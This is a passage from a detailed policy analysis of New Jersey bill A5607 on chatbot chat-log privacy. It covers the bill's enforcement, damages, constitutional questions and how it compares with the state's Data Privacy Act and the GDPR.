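The template sets a demanding standard for government access to chat logs by requiring a wiretap warrant. Police normally use wiretap orders to intercept communications as they happen, while an ordinary search warrant is often enough for messages that a company has already stored. The New Jersey Supreme Court made this distinction in a 2023 case about Facebook, ruling that investigators needed a wiretap order to receive a suspect's new posts every 15 minutes. Winters and colleagues would extend the higher standard to conversations from months or years ago.

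A5607 has probably dropped the rule on government demands. The official statement lists seven prohibitions and five requirements for providers, but none concerns government demands, and Giella does not mention any such rule either. EPIC would have good reason to advertise this protection, but when it described the bill's privacy safeguards after the vote, it named the limits on training, advertising and profiling. Still, the statement is incomplete, since it omits a ban, reported by Giella, on providers presenting a chatbot's answers as professional advice.

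Without the warrant rule, police would have whatever access existing law gives them. Two years of a user's chats would give investigators a lot of information, and the user may have assumed that nobody else would read them. The template would counter that assumption by forbidding providers from telling users that their chat logs are confidential.

The rule had drawbacks that might explain its removal. It made no exception for civil regulators, so the Attorney General could have needed a wiretap warrant to check whether a provider was deleting logs on time. It also limited only what the government could compel. The text would not clearly stop a company from volunteering chats to police, although the template's summary describes the bill as stopping companies from giving police access without the proper warrant.

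Wiretap orders are available only for certain crimes. A New Jersey bill described by BillTrack50, a legislation tracking service, would add stalking, cyber-harassment and identity theft to the list, which implies that they were not on it when the bill was drafted. Under the template's rule, police might then have been unable to obtain the chats of a stalker who had asked a chatbot to find his victim's new address. Marisa Sweeney, one of A5607's sponsors, also sponsors a bill that would make communications companies comply faster with certain search warrants in stalking cases, according to Insider NJ's *Sweeney, Simmons Bill to Strengthen Protections for Domestic Violence and Stalking Victims*. An ordinary search warrant, which requires a judge to find probable cause, would protect most users from casual searches and still let police investigate the stalker.

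## Penalties, lawsuits and legal objections

According to the official statement that Pizarro reprints, a provider that broke the chat log rules could face a civil penalty of $5,000 for each violation, and the Attorney General could seek an injunction, a court order to stop the practice. Harmed users could sue in the Superior Court, New Jersey's main trial court, for their actual damages or $5,000 per violation, whichever was greater. Users who won would also recover attorney fees and court costs.

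Giella mentions only actual damages in lawsuits by users, but the $5,000 alternative would matter more in practice because few people could put a dollar amount on the harm from a company's misuse of a conversation about their marriage.

### Who could sue, and over what

The statement allows users to sue over "certain provisions" but doesn't name them. The template by Winters and colleagues lets users sue over its data rules and its disclosure rules, such as the duty to tell people they are talking to a machine, but not over the monthly risk assessments. If A5607 makes the same distinction, as it probably does, users could sue over every chat log rule, from advertising to data security.

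The statement describes a somewhat different enforcement system from the template's.

| | January model bill | Official statement on A5607 |
|---|---|---|
| Public enforcers | Attorney General, district attorneys and municipalities | Attorney General |
| Civil penalty | No amount given | $5,000 per violation |
| Users' damages, data rules | Actual damages or $5,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation | Actual damages or $5,000 per violation |
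| Users' damages, disclosure rules | Actual damages or $5,000 in total | No separate limit mentioned |
| Punitive damages | For reckless and knowing violations | Not mentioned |
| Injunctions sought by users | Allowed | Not mentioned |

Only the Attorney General can enforce the state's general privacy law, so allowing private suits would be a large change. Some users might still be unable to take their claims to court. OpenAI's 2025 consumer terms, for example, required individual arbitration, a private process without a judge or jury, for most disputes with US users unless the user had opted out. Federal law generally requires courts to enforce such terms, and a state can't exempt its own privacy claims. The Attorney General could still sue because the office is not a party to the terms.

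### Whether a violation is enough

If a garden shop forgets to delete a customer's chat about tulip bulbs and keeps it for 26 months, it has broken the retention rule, but the customer would struggle to name any harm if nobody read the chat. The template avoids this problem by declaring that a violation of its data or disclosure rules "constitutes an injury in fact to a user."

It is unclear whether A5607 keeps that sentence. The official statement omits it and refers to a user "who has been harmed by a violation," which could mean users would have to prove harm. But the statement may only paraphrase the template, which also refers to a user "injured by a violation."

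In *Spade v. Select Comfort* (2018), New Jersey's Supreme Court interpreted a similar phrase in a law that awards money to an "aggrieved consumer" when a contract contains illegal terms. The court held that customers who had suffered no adverse consequences from those terms were not "aggrieved," although the harm did not have to be financial. Without the template's sentence, a judge could easily read "harmed" in A5607 the same way and dismiss the tulip customer's suit.

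The sentence would help less in federal court. Under the US Constitution, federal plaintiffs must have suffered a concrete injury, a requirement known as standing. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that lawmakers cannot create a concrete injury just by declaring one. TransUnion, a credit bureau, had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. Only the 1,853 whose reports it had sent to other businesses had standing to seek damages for the false alerts.

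By the same reasoning, a user would probably have standing if a provider sold their chat log, because courts have long treated disclosing private matters as a wrong. The tulip customer probably would not, but he could still try a state court, where the federal limit does not apply. Companies often move large class actions to federal court, but a federal judge who finds that the plaintiffs lack standing normally has to send the case back to state court.

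### What violations involving 100,000 users could cost

Suppose a provider used the chats of 100,000 New Jersey users to choose their ads for a month, and each user had 20 chats that month. The amount at stake would depend on how a court counted violations.

| One violation for each | Violations | Users' damages | Civil penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 100,000 | $500 million | $500 million |
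| Chat | 2 million | $10 billion | $10 billion |

The state and the users could both collect, so the total would be $1 billion on the first count and $20 billion on the second. The lower total equals a year of OpenAI's worldwide advertising revenue at the rate it reported in August 2026. 100,000 users would be a small share of the millions of New Jersey residents who have tried ChatGPT.

The need to prove harm could greatly reduce the users' damages. If only 2,000 of the 100,000 users could show that the ads had harmed them, their damages would be $10 million at one violation each. The template's sentence on injury could make a difference of $490 million in this example.

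Neither the template nor the official statement defines what counts as a single violation. A court might count violations by user, chat, message or ad. A provider could also break two rules with one chat if it both sold the chat and trained on it without consent. Keeping a log too long might be one violation or a new one every day. Lacking a security program might be one violation by the company or a separate one for each user whose data was left exposed.

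Illinois left a similar gap in its law on fingerprints and other biometric data. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the state's Supreme Court ruled that an employer violated the law every time it scanned a worker's fingerprint without proper consent. White Castle, a burger chain with about 9,500 affected workers, estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. Illinois legislators changed the law the next year so that each person could recover only once for repeated scans.

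New Jersey's legislators could settle the question before passing A5607. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, has published a chatbot bill that lets minors recover $100 to $750 "per user per incident," or their actual damages if greater. Under that formula, 100,000 users would recover a total of $10 million to $75 million if a court treated the month of ads as one incident.

Judges might also reduce an extreme total. Under the template, a court "may" award damages, which gives judges discretion, but the statement on A5607 describes a successful user as "entitled" to them. The Constitution forbids wildly disproportionate awards. In *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022), a federal appeals court told a trial judge to reconsider a $925 million award for about 1.85 million illegal robocalls at $500 each.

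The bill's civil penalty is no lower for a first offense. By contrast, New Jersey's existing law on undisclosed bots sets penalties of $2,500 for a first offense, $5,000 for a second and $10,000 for each one after that.

### Daniel's Law as a precedent

Daniel's Law, an existing New Jersey privacy law with fixed damages for each violation, has led to mass litigation. It is named after Daniel Anderl, whom a gunman killed in 2020 at the home of his mother, federal judge Esther Salas. The law lets judges, police officers and certain others demand that a company stop disclosing their home address or unlisted phone number. A company that fails to comply within ten business days owes at least $1,000 per violation.

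A 2023 amendment allowed people to transfer their claims. The company Atlas Data Privacy gathered claims from roughly 19,000 people and, starting in early 2024, sued more than 100 businesses. At one violation per person, all 19,000 claims against a single business would total $19 million. The statement on A5607 does not mention transferring claims, but class actions could combine users' claims in a similar way, and the amount per violation would be five times as high.

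The businesses argue that Daniel's Law violates the First Amendment by punishing them for publishing true information. A federal trial judge upheld the law in 2024, but only after interpreting it to require negligence. New Jersey's Supreme Court later found that people seeking damages do not have to prove anything about the company's state of mind, according to Law360's *NJ Justices Signaled Likely End To Daniel's Law, Experts Say*. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey, had hinted that such a finding could lead it to strike down the law.

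A federal judge refused to pause dozens of the suits, so the businesses have had to keep defending themselves in the meantime (Law360, *Data Brokers Can't Pause Judicial Privacy Law Fight*). The Third Circuit also refused to pause discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, while it considered the First Amendment challenge (Law360, *3rd Circ. Refuses To Pause Daniel's Law Cases Amid Appeal*). In a separate case, the Fourth Circuit held that West Virginia's version of the law is unconstitutional (Law360, *4th Circuit Says W.Va. Daniel's Law Is Unconstitutional*). That decision does not bind courts in New Jersey, but the Third Circuit may find it persuasive.

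A5607 seems to allow damages for innocent mistakes, the feature that put Daniel's Law at risk. The template reserves punitive damages for "reckless and knowing violations," which implies that a user could collect the ordinary $5,000 even if the company was not at fault. A5607 is easier to defend than Daniel's Law in another respect, because most of its data rules limit what a company does with private conversations, not what it publishes. Legislators could reduce the risk by requiring at least negligence for the $5,000.

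### The October 19 hearing and the dispute over liability

Pizarro's account of the hearing mostly covers supporters. Joe Danielsen, the committee's chair, presented the bill mainly as a safety measure that would treat a chatbot as a product and require its provider to take care not to injure anyone. Kara Williams of EPIC said the liability framework and the privacy protections were "equally important". Beverly Brown Ruggia, speaking for two consumer groups, called the bill "the right approach" and urged legislators to act before they had a mistake to correct.

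EPIC also submitted written testimony, which Giella quotes. EPIC stated that a third of adults had used chatbots and listed harms such as suicide, sexual exploitation, financial scams and "AI psychosis." It predicted that these harms would grow because chatbots are "almost entirely unregulated." Most of the listed harms involve dangerous answers, so they support the bill's safety rules more than they support a $5,000 payment when a provider deletes a log late.

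Pizarro quotes skeptical committee members but no industry witness. Gadget Review's *New Jersey Wants to Make AI Companies Pay $5,000 for Every Violation* repeats a warning from one critic, named only as Christie and first quoted in the *ABA Journal*, that the fixed damages would expose companies to outsized litigation. Reclaim the Net's *New Jersey Wants “Accountable” Chatbots, But At What Privacy Cost?* includes EPIC's answer that many major chatbot companies have shown they "will not voluntarily prioritize user safety over profits."

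Illinois legislators have considered a narrower bill, HB 5044, the *Chatbot Provider Liability Act*, which EPIC (2026) describes as based on the template's liability section alone. An injured user could seek actual damages and an injunction under the bill (Illinois General Assembly, 2026). The official synopsis lists no fixed sum per violation.

NetChoice, a technology trade association, opposed even that version. It argued that chatbots change constantly and that the same answer can help one user and harm another, so strict liability would make providers pay without limit for harms they could not foresee. It added that Illinois's fraud and negligence laws already cover real wrongs.

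Those arguments are somewhat persuasive against strict liability for a chatbot's answers, but weak against the chat log rules, because a provider knows whether it sells conversations and can stop. Christie's complaint about the size of the damages is more relevant, especially while nobody knows how a court would count violations.

### Free speech

Many of the chat log rules limit what a company may do with information, and the First Amendment protects some uses of information as speech. The most relevant precedent is the US Supreme Court's 2011 decision in *Sorrell v. IMS Health*. Pharmacies were selling records of the drugs individual doctors prescribed, and drug companies used the records to tailor their sales pitches. Vermont banned the sale and use of these records for marketing unless the doctor consented, but still let researchers and others obtain them. The Court struck down the law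 6–3 because it singled out marketing, and drug companies in particular, for worse treatment.

The template's advertising rule has a similar weakness. A provider may use a chat to sell its own subscription but not to choose another company's paid ad. Vermont at least let doctors consent to the marketing use, but the template doesn't give users that option.

Courts usually review restrictions on commercial speech more leniently than restrictions on political speech. The state must still show that its rule directly serves an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. A judge could reasonably ask why New Jersey did not simply require companies to get consent before using chats for ads, as the template does for training.

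The state could reasonably reply that the records in *Sorrell* described doctors' professional decisions and did not name patients, while a chat log can contain things a person has told nobody else. A provider could also still advertise any product, as long as it did not use the conversation to do so. The Court suggested that Vermont would have had a stronger case if it had allowed disclosure of the records only in a few well-justified situations.

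The ban on selling chat logs comes closer to that description, because it applies whatever the buyer plans to do with them. The consent rule for training also looks safer than the advertising rule. In 2021, an Illinois judge refused to dismiss a suit accusing Clearview AI, a face recognition company, of collecting faceprints without the consent that state law required. Clearview had argued that the law violated its freedom of speech. The duties to delete old logs, provide downloads and keep data secure restrict little speech, if any.

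If a court struck down the advertising rule, it would probably leave the rest of the law in force. Both a clause in the template and a general New Jersey statute support that outcome. Adding a consent exception would make the advertising rule easier to defend, but it would also bring back the pressure on users to consent, which a flat ban prevents.

### Geographic reach and interstate commerce

The committee advanced A5607 without settling whom the bill would protect. The template's definition of a user has no limit on where the person lives or chats. Read literally, it would let a Texan sue a California company in New Jersey. A court would almost certainly reject that reading, since judges normally presume that a state's laws apply only within its borders.

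Other cases are harder because only the user or only the provider has a tie to the state. For example, a New Jersey resident might use ChatGPT while on vacation in Florida, or a customer in Philadelphia might ask the New Jersey garden shop about a delivery.

Two other New Jersey bills deal with the problem more clearly. A4732, on AI companions, defines a user as someone who uses the companion "within the State," which would leave out a resident vacationing elsewhere. The *GAI Accountability Act*, or A5090, covers platforms that do business in the state, are based there or operate from there, and those that its residents can access. A5607's sponsors could follow A4732 and protect anyone who is in New Jersey when they use a chatbot. They would have to decide separately whether to protect residents who travel.

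The bill's unclear geographic reach could also lead to a constitutional challenge. Because the Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, courts can strike down a state law that burdens that commerce far more than its local benefits justify. A provider could argue that the bill would force it to redesign a national service, or to track every user's location so that it could apply different rules in New Jersey.

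That argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court decided *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. The Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although farmers in other states raise nearly all the pork Californians eat. The ban treated California and out-of-state farmers alike, as A5607 would treat local and outside companies. Providers also already adapt ads and features to a user's location. A version of the bill limited to people in New Jersey would very likely survive this objection.

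### Federal preemption

Congress can override, or preempt, state law. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Donald Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the order, he also asked his advisers to draft legislation that would preempt state laws that conflict with his AI policy.

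An executive order by itself cannot cancel a state law. The task force would need to persuade a judge that A5607 violated the Constitution or an existing federal law, probably with the same arguments about speech and interstate commerce that a company would make. The order told the president's advisers not to propose overriding state laws on child safety, but that exception would do little to shield A5607, because the bill protects users of all ages.

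Congress had apparently not passed a general preemption law by early December 2026, and business groups were still asking for one that fall. Jack Ramirez of the New Jersey Business and Industry Association told an Assembly committee on October 19 that his group preferred a uniform federal framework, though he was speaking about three other AI bills, not A5607 (Seewald, 2026, *Macurdy AI bills draw warnings about costs, rapidly advancing AI models*).

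The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act could affect A5607's rules for children because it overrides state rules that are inconsistent with its protections for those under 13. In *Jones v. Google* (2023), a federal appeals court in California held that states may still let people sue over conduct that the federal act also forbids. A flat ban on training with children's chats would go further than the act's consent rules, so a provider might argue that the ban is inconsistent with the act. The state could reply that stricter protection for children does not conflict with the act's purpose.

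### Cost, conflicting rules and lobbying

At the same hearing, Ramirez warned that the three bills could be "detrimental" to small and medium-sized AI companies. He objected to a "patchwork" of state requirements and said some companies might not offer certain products in New Jersey. According to Seewald, Andrew Macurdy, who sponsors the bills, replied that companies would take stronger precautions if they faced a real chance of civil liability.

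The concern about cost also applies to A5607, but more to some of its rules than others. A garden shop that has never sold its customers' chats or used them for training could follow the rules on sale and training for free. It would still have to pay for deletion, downloads and security, and it could face a penalty far out of proportion to its size. If the shop kept 400 chats for a month longer than allowed and each one counted as a violation, the civil penalty would be $2 million. Legislators could give small businesses time to correct a first violation, or lower the penalty when no one was harmed.

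Conflicting state rules are a realistic worry. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills introduced in 2026 and describes the requirements as increasingly fragmented. But rules can differ without conflicting. A company could obey several limits on training or retention by following the strictest. If another state required it to keep certain logs for three years, A5607's exception for retention "required by law" would probably allow that.

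Ross Barnes, the British AI consultant, sees this as an advantage. He told Giella that companies would build to the strictest standard "rather than run fifty versions," and he thinks product safety rules have always spread this way. People elsewhere would then get some of New Jersey's protections, but legislators they never voted for would have made the choice for them. Barnes also cautioned against rules that freeze today's technology.

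*Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that Google and other technology companies are helping to draft state chatbot safety laws while lobbying for exemptions for some of their main products. A5607's broad definition of a chatbot would be an obvious target for such lobbying. Limiting the bill to companion chatbots would spare the garden shop, but it could also exempt general assistants such as Gemini.

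## How the bill compares with New Jersey's existing privacy law

Large chatbot companies already have to follow the New Jersey Data Privacy Act, a general privacy law that took effect on January 15, 2025, and covers personal data of every kind. Its text, the New Jersey Legislature's *NJ S332* (2023), does not mention chatbots or artificial intelligence. But a conversation saved under a user's account is normally personal data, so much of the Act applies to it.

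### What the Act requires

The Act covers companies that do business in New Jersey or aim products at its residents, if they handle the personal data of at least 100,000 residents in a calendar year, not counting data used only to complete payments. The threshold falls to 25,000 for companies that earn money or get a discount by selling personal data. Only New Jersey residents count, so a chatbot with two million users nationwide could easily stay below the higher threshold. The Act exempts banks and insurers of any size.

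The Act protects people only in their private lives. An accountant has rights under it when she asks a chatbot about her own divorce, but not when she asks about a client's tax return. In the model bill's wording, A5607 protects any natural person who uses a chatbot, whether for private or work purposes.

The existing law lets residents see, correct and delete their personal data and get a portable copy. They can also opt out of targeted advertising, the sale of their data, and profiling that contributes to serious decisions about them, such as whether they get a loan, a job or health care. A browser setting can automatically send the opt-out for advertising and sale to every site they visit.

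The Act gives sensitive data stronger protection by requiring companies to get consent to process it. Sensitive data includes data revealing a person's health, religion, sex life or immigration status. The Act defines consent in much the same way as the model bill does. A user can withdraw consent as easily as they gave it, and the company then has 15 days to stop processing the data.

For users aged 13 to 16, a company needs the teenager's own consent for the three uses that adults can only opt out of. This requirement applies only if the company knows the user's age or willfully disregards it, which is harder to prove than the model bill's "knows or should know" standard. The company must follow the federal children's privacy rules for any child it knows is under 13.

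The next table compares the Act with A5607. The right-hand column follows the January model bill where the official statement on A5607 is vague.

| Subject | New Jersey Data Privacy Act | A5607 |
|---|---|---|
| Small companies | Exempt below the thresholds | No general exemption |
| Advertising | Users can opt out of ads based on their activity across unrelated companies' sites | No use of chat logs to choose or tailor ads |
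| Sale | Users can opt out; since June 2026, no sale of sensitive data | No sale of chat logs |
| Training | No specific rule; consent for sensitive data unless an exception applies | Consent from adults; no training on minors' data |
| Profiling | Users can opt out if it contributes to serious decisions | Only as far as a user's express request requires |
| Retention | No fixed limit | Two years, unless the law requires longer |
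| Access | A free copy once a year, normally within 45 days | A download at any time |
| Deletion | At the user's request | No right to early deletion |
| Enforcement | Attorney General only | Attorney General and harmed users |

### Ads matched to a conversation

A resident who opts out of targeted advertising under the Act can still get ads based on their chats. The Act defines targeted advertising as ads chosen by predicting a person's interests from their activities "over time and across nonaffiliated" websites or apps. The definition excludes ads based on activity within a company's own sites and apps, as well as ads that fit a current search or visit.

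A5607 would forbid three kinds of ads that the existing law's opt-out doesn't cover. If someone asks ChatGPT about running shoes and sees a shoe ad, both exclusions apply. An ad based on last month's chats is also excluded, because those chats took place in OpenAI's own app. So is an Instagram ad that Meta picks based on a conversation with its AI, since Meta runs both services.

The opt-out would apply if OpenAI chose the ad using a record of purchases on other companies' websites. A5607's advertising rule doesn't cover that kind of data, so each law would cover something the other doesn't. The opt-out could also apply to a software firm that ran chatbots for several hundred unrelated shops and used customers' chats with one shop to pick ads at another.

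The Act does restrict ads based on sensitive data, even if they don't count as targeted advertising. Sore knees are arguably a physical health condition, which would make them sensitive data. The chatbot can discuss them without separate consent because the Act lets a company provide a service that the user has specifically requested. A paid ad is not part of that service, so OpenAI would probably need consent to choose an ad based on the knee pain, though not one based on a question about shoe prices. Under A5607, consent would not be enough for either ad.

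### Opt-outs, consent and bans

The Act generally lets companies use ordinary personal data until a user objects, so it does little for people who never look at their settings. A5607 would protect those people by default. The Act narrows this difference for advertising and data sales by letting users opt out through an automatic browser signal, but it gives them no right to opt out of having their data used for training.

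The Act's definition of profiling is broader than the model bill's in most respects. It includes automated predictions about someone's finances, health, interests or movements, while the model bill's definition covers personality and behavioral characteristics. But the Act's opt-out applies to far fewer uses. When a company estimates from a user's chats that she is short of money, she can opt out if the estimate helps a lender decide on her loan, but not if it only helps the company decide which subscription to offer her.

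A5607 might not treat that estimate as profiling, because being short of money is not clearly a behavioral characteristic. The bill would forbid a secret score of how emotionally dependent she is on the chatbot. The Act's opt-out would not cover that score unless it contributed to a serious decision, though the Act might require consent if the score revealed a mental health condition.

The Act also lets a company offer customers a discount in exchange for permission to sell their data, if it explains the exchange clearly. A5607 would bar a chatbot provider from charging less to users who agree to let their data be used for training.

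### A duty to minimize data and a fixed limit

Under the Act, a company may collect only the personal data that is adequate, relevant and reasonably necessary for the purposes it has disclosed. It needs consent to process data for an unrelated purpose, and storage counts as processing. These duties discourage companies from keeping old chats unnecessarily, but they set no date for deleting them.

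The company also writes the disclosure. If its privacy notice says it saves conversations so users can return to them, it has a plausible reason to keep a chat from 2026 until 2036. That reason would not be enough under A5607's two-year limit, and an investigator could check compliance by looking at the dates on the stored chats.

The Act's flexible duty can sometimes protect users better than the bill's fixed two-year limit. Once an airline has paid a passenger for a lost suitcase, it may have no further use for most of what she told its chatbot. If the airline stores the chat for another year, the Act gives her a reason to object, while the two-year limit alone would allow it. The limit would not replace the Act's duty, so a large airline would have to comply with both.

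The Act also gives users a right to early deletion, which the model bill lacks. A user who regrets telling a chatbot about an affair can ask the company that same night to delete the conversation. The company has 45 days to respond and can take another 45 if the request is complex.

### Who can enforce the rules

If the company ignores that request, the user can appeal to the company and then complain to the state's Division of Consumer Affairs, but she can't sue under the Act, which only the Attorney General can enforce. This protects companies from lawsuits over trivial mistakes, but it makes a user's rights depend on the staff and priorities of one office. A5607 would let harmed users sue for damages, and the official statement on the bill gives a minimum of $5,000 per violation.

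The state can seek higher penalties under the existing law. Bloomberg Law's *Business Groups Ask New Jersey To Narrow Data Broker Definition* (2025) gives maximums of $10,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for later ones, compared with $5,000 under A5607. Until July 2026, the Act gave companies 30 days to fix curable violations before the state took them to court. The Attorney General might prefer to use the Act for conduct that broke both laws.

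The Act's ban on private suits would almost certainly not block claims under A5607, because that ban applies only to violations of the Act. An earlier draft also ruled out using the Act as a basis for suits "under any other law," but the New Jersey Legislature removed those words in December 2023.

### Training and the rules that expired

The Act lets a company train AI models on ordinary personal data without consent if training is compatible with the purposes the company has disclosed. Training on sensitive data is harder to justify without consent. But the Act has an exception for "internal research to develop, improve, or repair products, services, or technology." A chatbot company could argue that this exception covers training on all its users' chats, including those about depression or abortion.

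The company would have to prove that the exception applied and that its use of the data was necessary, reasonable and proportionate. A regulator could argue that a model sold to millions of customers is not "internal," and the Act doesn't settle the question.

On June 2, 2025, the Division of Consumer Affairs proposed rules to settle whether training AI counts as internal research under the Act. It would have counted only if the person had affirmatively consented. The proposal was less strict than A5607 because training without that consent would have fallen under the Act's ordinary duties, which do not require consent for every compatible use of ordinary chats.

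According to Wiley's *New Jersey Proposes New Privacy Rules That Would Impact Compliance*, the proposal would also have required companies to delete sensitive data once a user revoked consent to its use, and to update their risk assessments for profiling every year.

EPIC and the Consumer Federation of America, two of the three groups behind the People-First model bill, joined three other groups in submitting *Comments on Proposed Rulemaking Under the New Jersey Data Privacy Act*. The groups argued that the Act itself "falls short" of what people need. They supported the proposed definitions of "sale" and "de-identified data" but wanted to change the definition of "personal data" (Consumer Federation of America (2025)). Industry groups objected to several definitions and to the restriction on AI training.

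The public could comment on the proposed rules under New Jersey's privacy law until August 1, 2025, and WilmerHale expected the state to adopt final rules in 2026 (*New Jersey Announces Proposed Rules under the State's Comprehensive Privacy Law*, 2025). But Governor Phil Murphy's administration missed its last publication deadline on January 8, 2026, leaving the decision to Governor Mikie Sherrill, who took office on January 20 (Troutman Pepper Locke, *Update on New Jersey's Proposed Privacy Regulations*, 2026).

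Sherrill's administration did not adopt the proposed regulations either. The same law firm reports in *New Jersey's Proposed Data Privacy Regulations Have Expired* (2026) that the proposal expired on June 2, 2026, a year after publication. The state would have to publish a new proposal and invite comments again before adopting any rules. A5607 would settle the training question for chatbots without waiting for that process, but not for other products, such as a photo app that trained a model on its users' pictures.

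### The 2026 laws on data brokers and children

New Jersey tightened its rules on selling data four weeks after the proposal expired. Legislators introduced A5328 on June 28, 2026, and passed it 53–20 in the Assembly and 25–15 in the Senate. It became law as P.L.2026, c.25 two days after its introduction (LegiScan's *NJ A5328* (2026)). The law mainly regulates data brokers, companies that sell information about people with whom they have no direct relationship.

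The law also amended the Data Privacy Act to ban the sale of sensitive data. Faegre Drinker's *New Jersey Enacts Sweeping Data Broker and Data Collector Registration Law* (2026) explains that the ban covers companies of every size, took effect immediately and applies even when the consumer consents. A chatbot provider therefore may not sell a conversation that reveals a user's depression or immigration status, whether or not A5607 passes. All data collected from a child known to be under 13 counts as sensitive, so the provider may not sell any of that child's chats.

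A5607 would extend the ban to the rest of a user's chats and to older children. Under current law, a provider could sell a 15-year-old's questions about algebra if she consented, or an adult's plans for opening a bakery if he had not opted out. BillTrack50's *NJ A5328* (2026) describes the data broker law as also requiring consent for targeted ads to minors, but this probably restates the 2023 rule for teenagers.

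The penalty for selling sensitive data can be much higher than under A5607. Data brokers and "data collectors" face $50,000 for each record. The law defines data collectors as businesses that gather data directly from customers and then provide it to brokers. If a chatbot company sold a broker 1,000 conversations about depression, and each counted as one record, the company would owe $50 million. A company that sold the conversations directly to a drug maker would also violate the ban, but it might not be a data collector, so the smaller penalties in the Data Privacy Act might apply instead.

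Enforcement was uncertain soon after the law passed. Faegre Drinker cites a July 10 news report in which an anonymous senior official said the administration would not enforce the law until legislators fixed certain defects. The Division of Consumer Affairs said only that it would issue guidance and consider how to enforce the sales ban fairly. The law's public registry of brokers and data collectors is due to open in spring 2027.

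Sherrill signed the New Jersey Kids Code Act, which governs the design of children's online services, on August 11, 2026. EPIC's lawyers had testified in support of it, and A5607 sponsor Marisa Sweeney was one of its sponsors. According to the New Jersey School Boards Association (2026), the act limits the data that companies can collect and keep from children and requires them to set children's privacy settings to the highest level by default.

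It is less clear which chatbots the Kids Code covers. The New Jersey Governor's Office announcement *New Laws Establish an Age-Appropriate Design Code and Social Media Research Center* refers to "certain online service providers" and focuses on social media. If a chatbot is covered, its provider might have to delete a child's conversations well before A5607's two-year limit. In the same announcement, Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, notes that the Kids Code includes a private right of action. Legislators have therefore already allowed private suits under one online safety law, although the Data Privacy Act does not allow them.

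### A small company before and after A5607

Suppose a startup runs a chatbot for people going through a divorce. It has 12,000 users in New Jersey, all adults, and handles no other residents' data, so it is below both of the Data Privacy Act's thresholds, even if it sells data. The table shows how state privacy law treats some of its possible practices now and how A5607 would change that treatment.

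| Practice | Now | With A5607 |
|---|---|---|
| Using a chat to choose which divorce lawyer's ad to show | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Training on chats | Allowed | Needs affirmative consent |
| Selling a chat about who should keep the house | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Selling a chat about a user's depression | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Keeping chats for five years | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Refusing to give a user a copy | Allowed | Forbidden |
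| Refusing to delete a chat after a week | Allowed | Allowed |

Under New Jersey's general consumer fraud law, the state could already sue the startup for deceiving customers if the startup promised never to train on chats and then did so. But the startup could avoid such a suit by making no such promise.

A threshold based on the number of people doesn't account for how much each person discloses. The startup's 12,000 users may have told it far more about themselves than 100,000 customers tell a shoe store. The threshold makes more sense for a garden shop whose chatbot answers questions about deliveries. Without it, the shop would have to pay for downloads and deletion schedules that few customers needed. Legislators could give small businesses a simpler version of those duties but still forbid them to sell conversations.

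The startup's users would still have no right to have their chats deleted early, because the Act's right to deletion doesn't cover such a small company and the model bill doesn't include one. If a user asked the startup to erase a chat after a week, it could refuse. Adding a deletion right to A5607 would help users of small chatbots most, because users of large ones already have that right under the Act.

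### How the laws would apply together

A large provider would have to follow both laws, and where they differed, it could usually comply with both by following the stricter rule. The Act's thresholds apply only to the Act, so falling below them would not exempt a provider from A5607.

If a New Jersey resident told ChatGPT about her depression, OpenAI could not sell the conversation under either law, and A5607 would also bar OpenAI from using it to choose her ads. To train on the conversation, OpenAI would need her affirmative consent under A5607 and probably her consent to the use of sensitive data under the Act. One well-designed screen could meet both requirements. If she later withdrew her consent, OpenAI would normally have 15 days under the Act to stop using the conversation, which partly makes up for the model bill's lack of a rule on withdrawing consent.

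The Act would let her ask OpenAI to delete the conversation at any time. If she didn't, A5607 would normally require deletion after two years. OpenAI might want to keep it longer in case she sued, and the Act does not restrict keeping data to prepare for legal claims. But the Act only permits this storage, so A5607's exception for retention "required by law" would not apply.

The Act's other exceptions would not carry over to A5607 either. The Act lets a company take immediate steps to protect someone's life, while the model bill's parental consent rule has no exception for a child in danger. The Act also doesn't count a transfer as a sale if the data goes to a company under the same ownership or to the buyer of a failing business. The model bill is unclear about transfers under the same ownership and does not exempt transfers to a buyer. New Jersey's legislators could fix the consent rule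 by copying the Act's emergency exception into A5607. The exclusion for business transfers needs more thought, because it would let a buyer acquire years of intimate conversations from people who had never dealt with that buyer.

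## How the bill compares with European, federal and other states' rules

European law already protects most chat logs, but mostly through general principles, while A5607 would set specific bans and a deadline. The main European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied across the European Union since May 2018. It covers nearly all business use of information about identifiable people, including by American companies that offer services in the EU. It has no minimum number of users, so even the garden-supply shop would have to comply if it sold to customers in France.

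### Purpose and storage limits in Europe

Under the GDPR's principle of purpose limitation, a company must state why it collects data and may not later use the data for an incompatible purpose. If a company saves a conversation about a custody dispute so the user can return to it, the company can't simply pass that conversation to its marketing department. Under a second principle, storage limitation, the company may not keep data in identifiable form longer than its purposes require.

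The GDPR sets no fixed time limit for keeping chat logs. A man in Germany could keep a symptom diary with a chatbot for ten years, while A5607 would make the provider delete each entry after two. But A5607 would also let a hotel keep a chat about a guest's parking question for two years, which the hotel could hardly justify under European law.

This flexible standard is harder to enforce, because a regulator has to examine a company's reasons for keeping data, not just the dates on its files. In October 2024, the EU's Court of Justice made the standard somewhat firmer in a case that the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems brought against Meta. The court held that a social network may not use all the data it has about a person for targeted ads without limits on time or the kind of data, but it did not set a maximum period.

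Europeans can also ask a company to send them a copy of their data or delete it, and the company normally has a month to respond. Users would get their data faster under A5607's download right, but the model bill has no right to early deletion.

### Training and "legitimate interests"

A company needs one of six legal grounds to use personal data under the GDPR. Consent is one. Another, called "legitimate interests," lets a company act without asking first if it meets three conditions:

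- it has a lawful and clearly defined interest
- it needs the data to pursue that interest
- the interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh its own

People can object afterward, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue.

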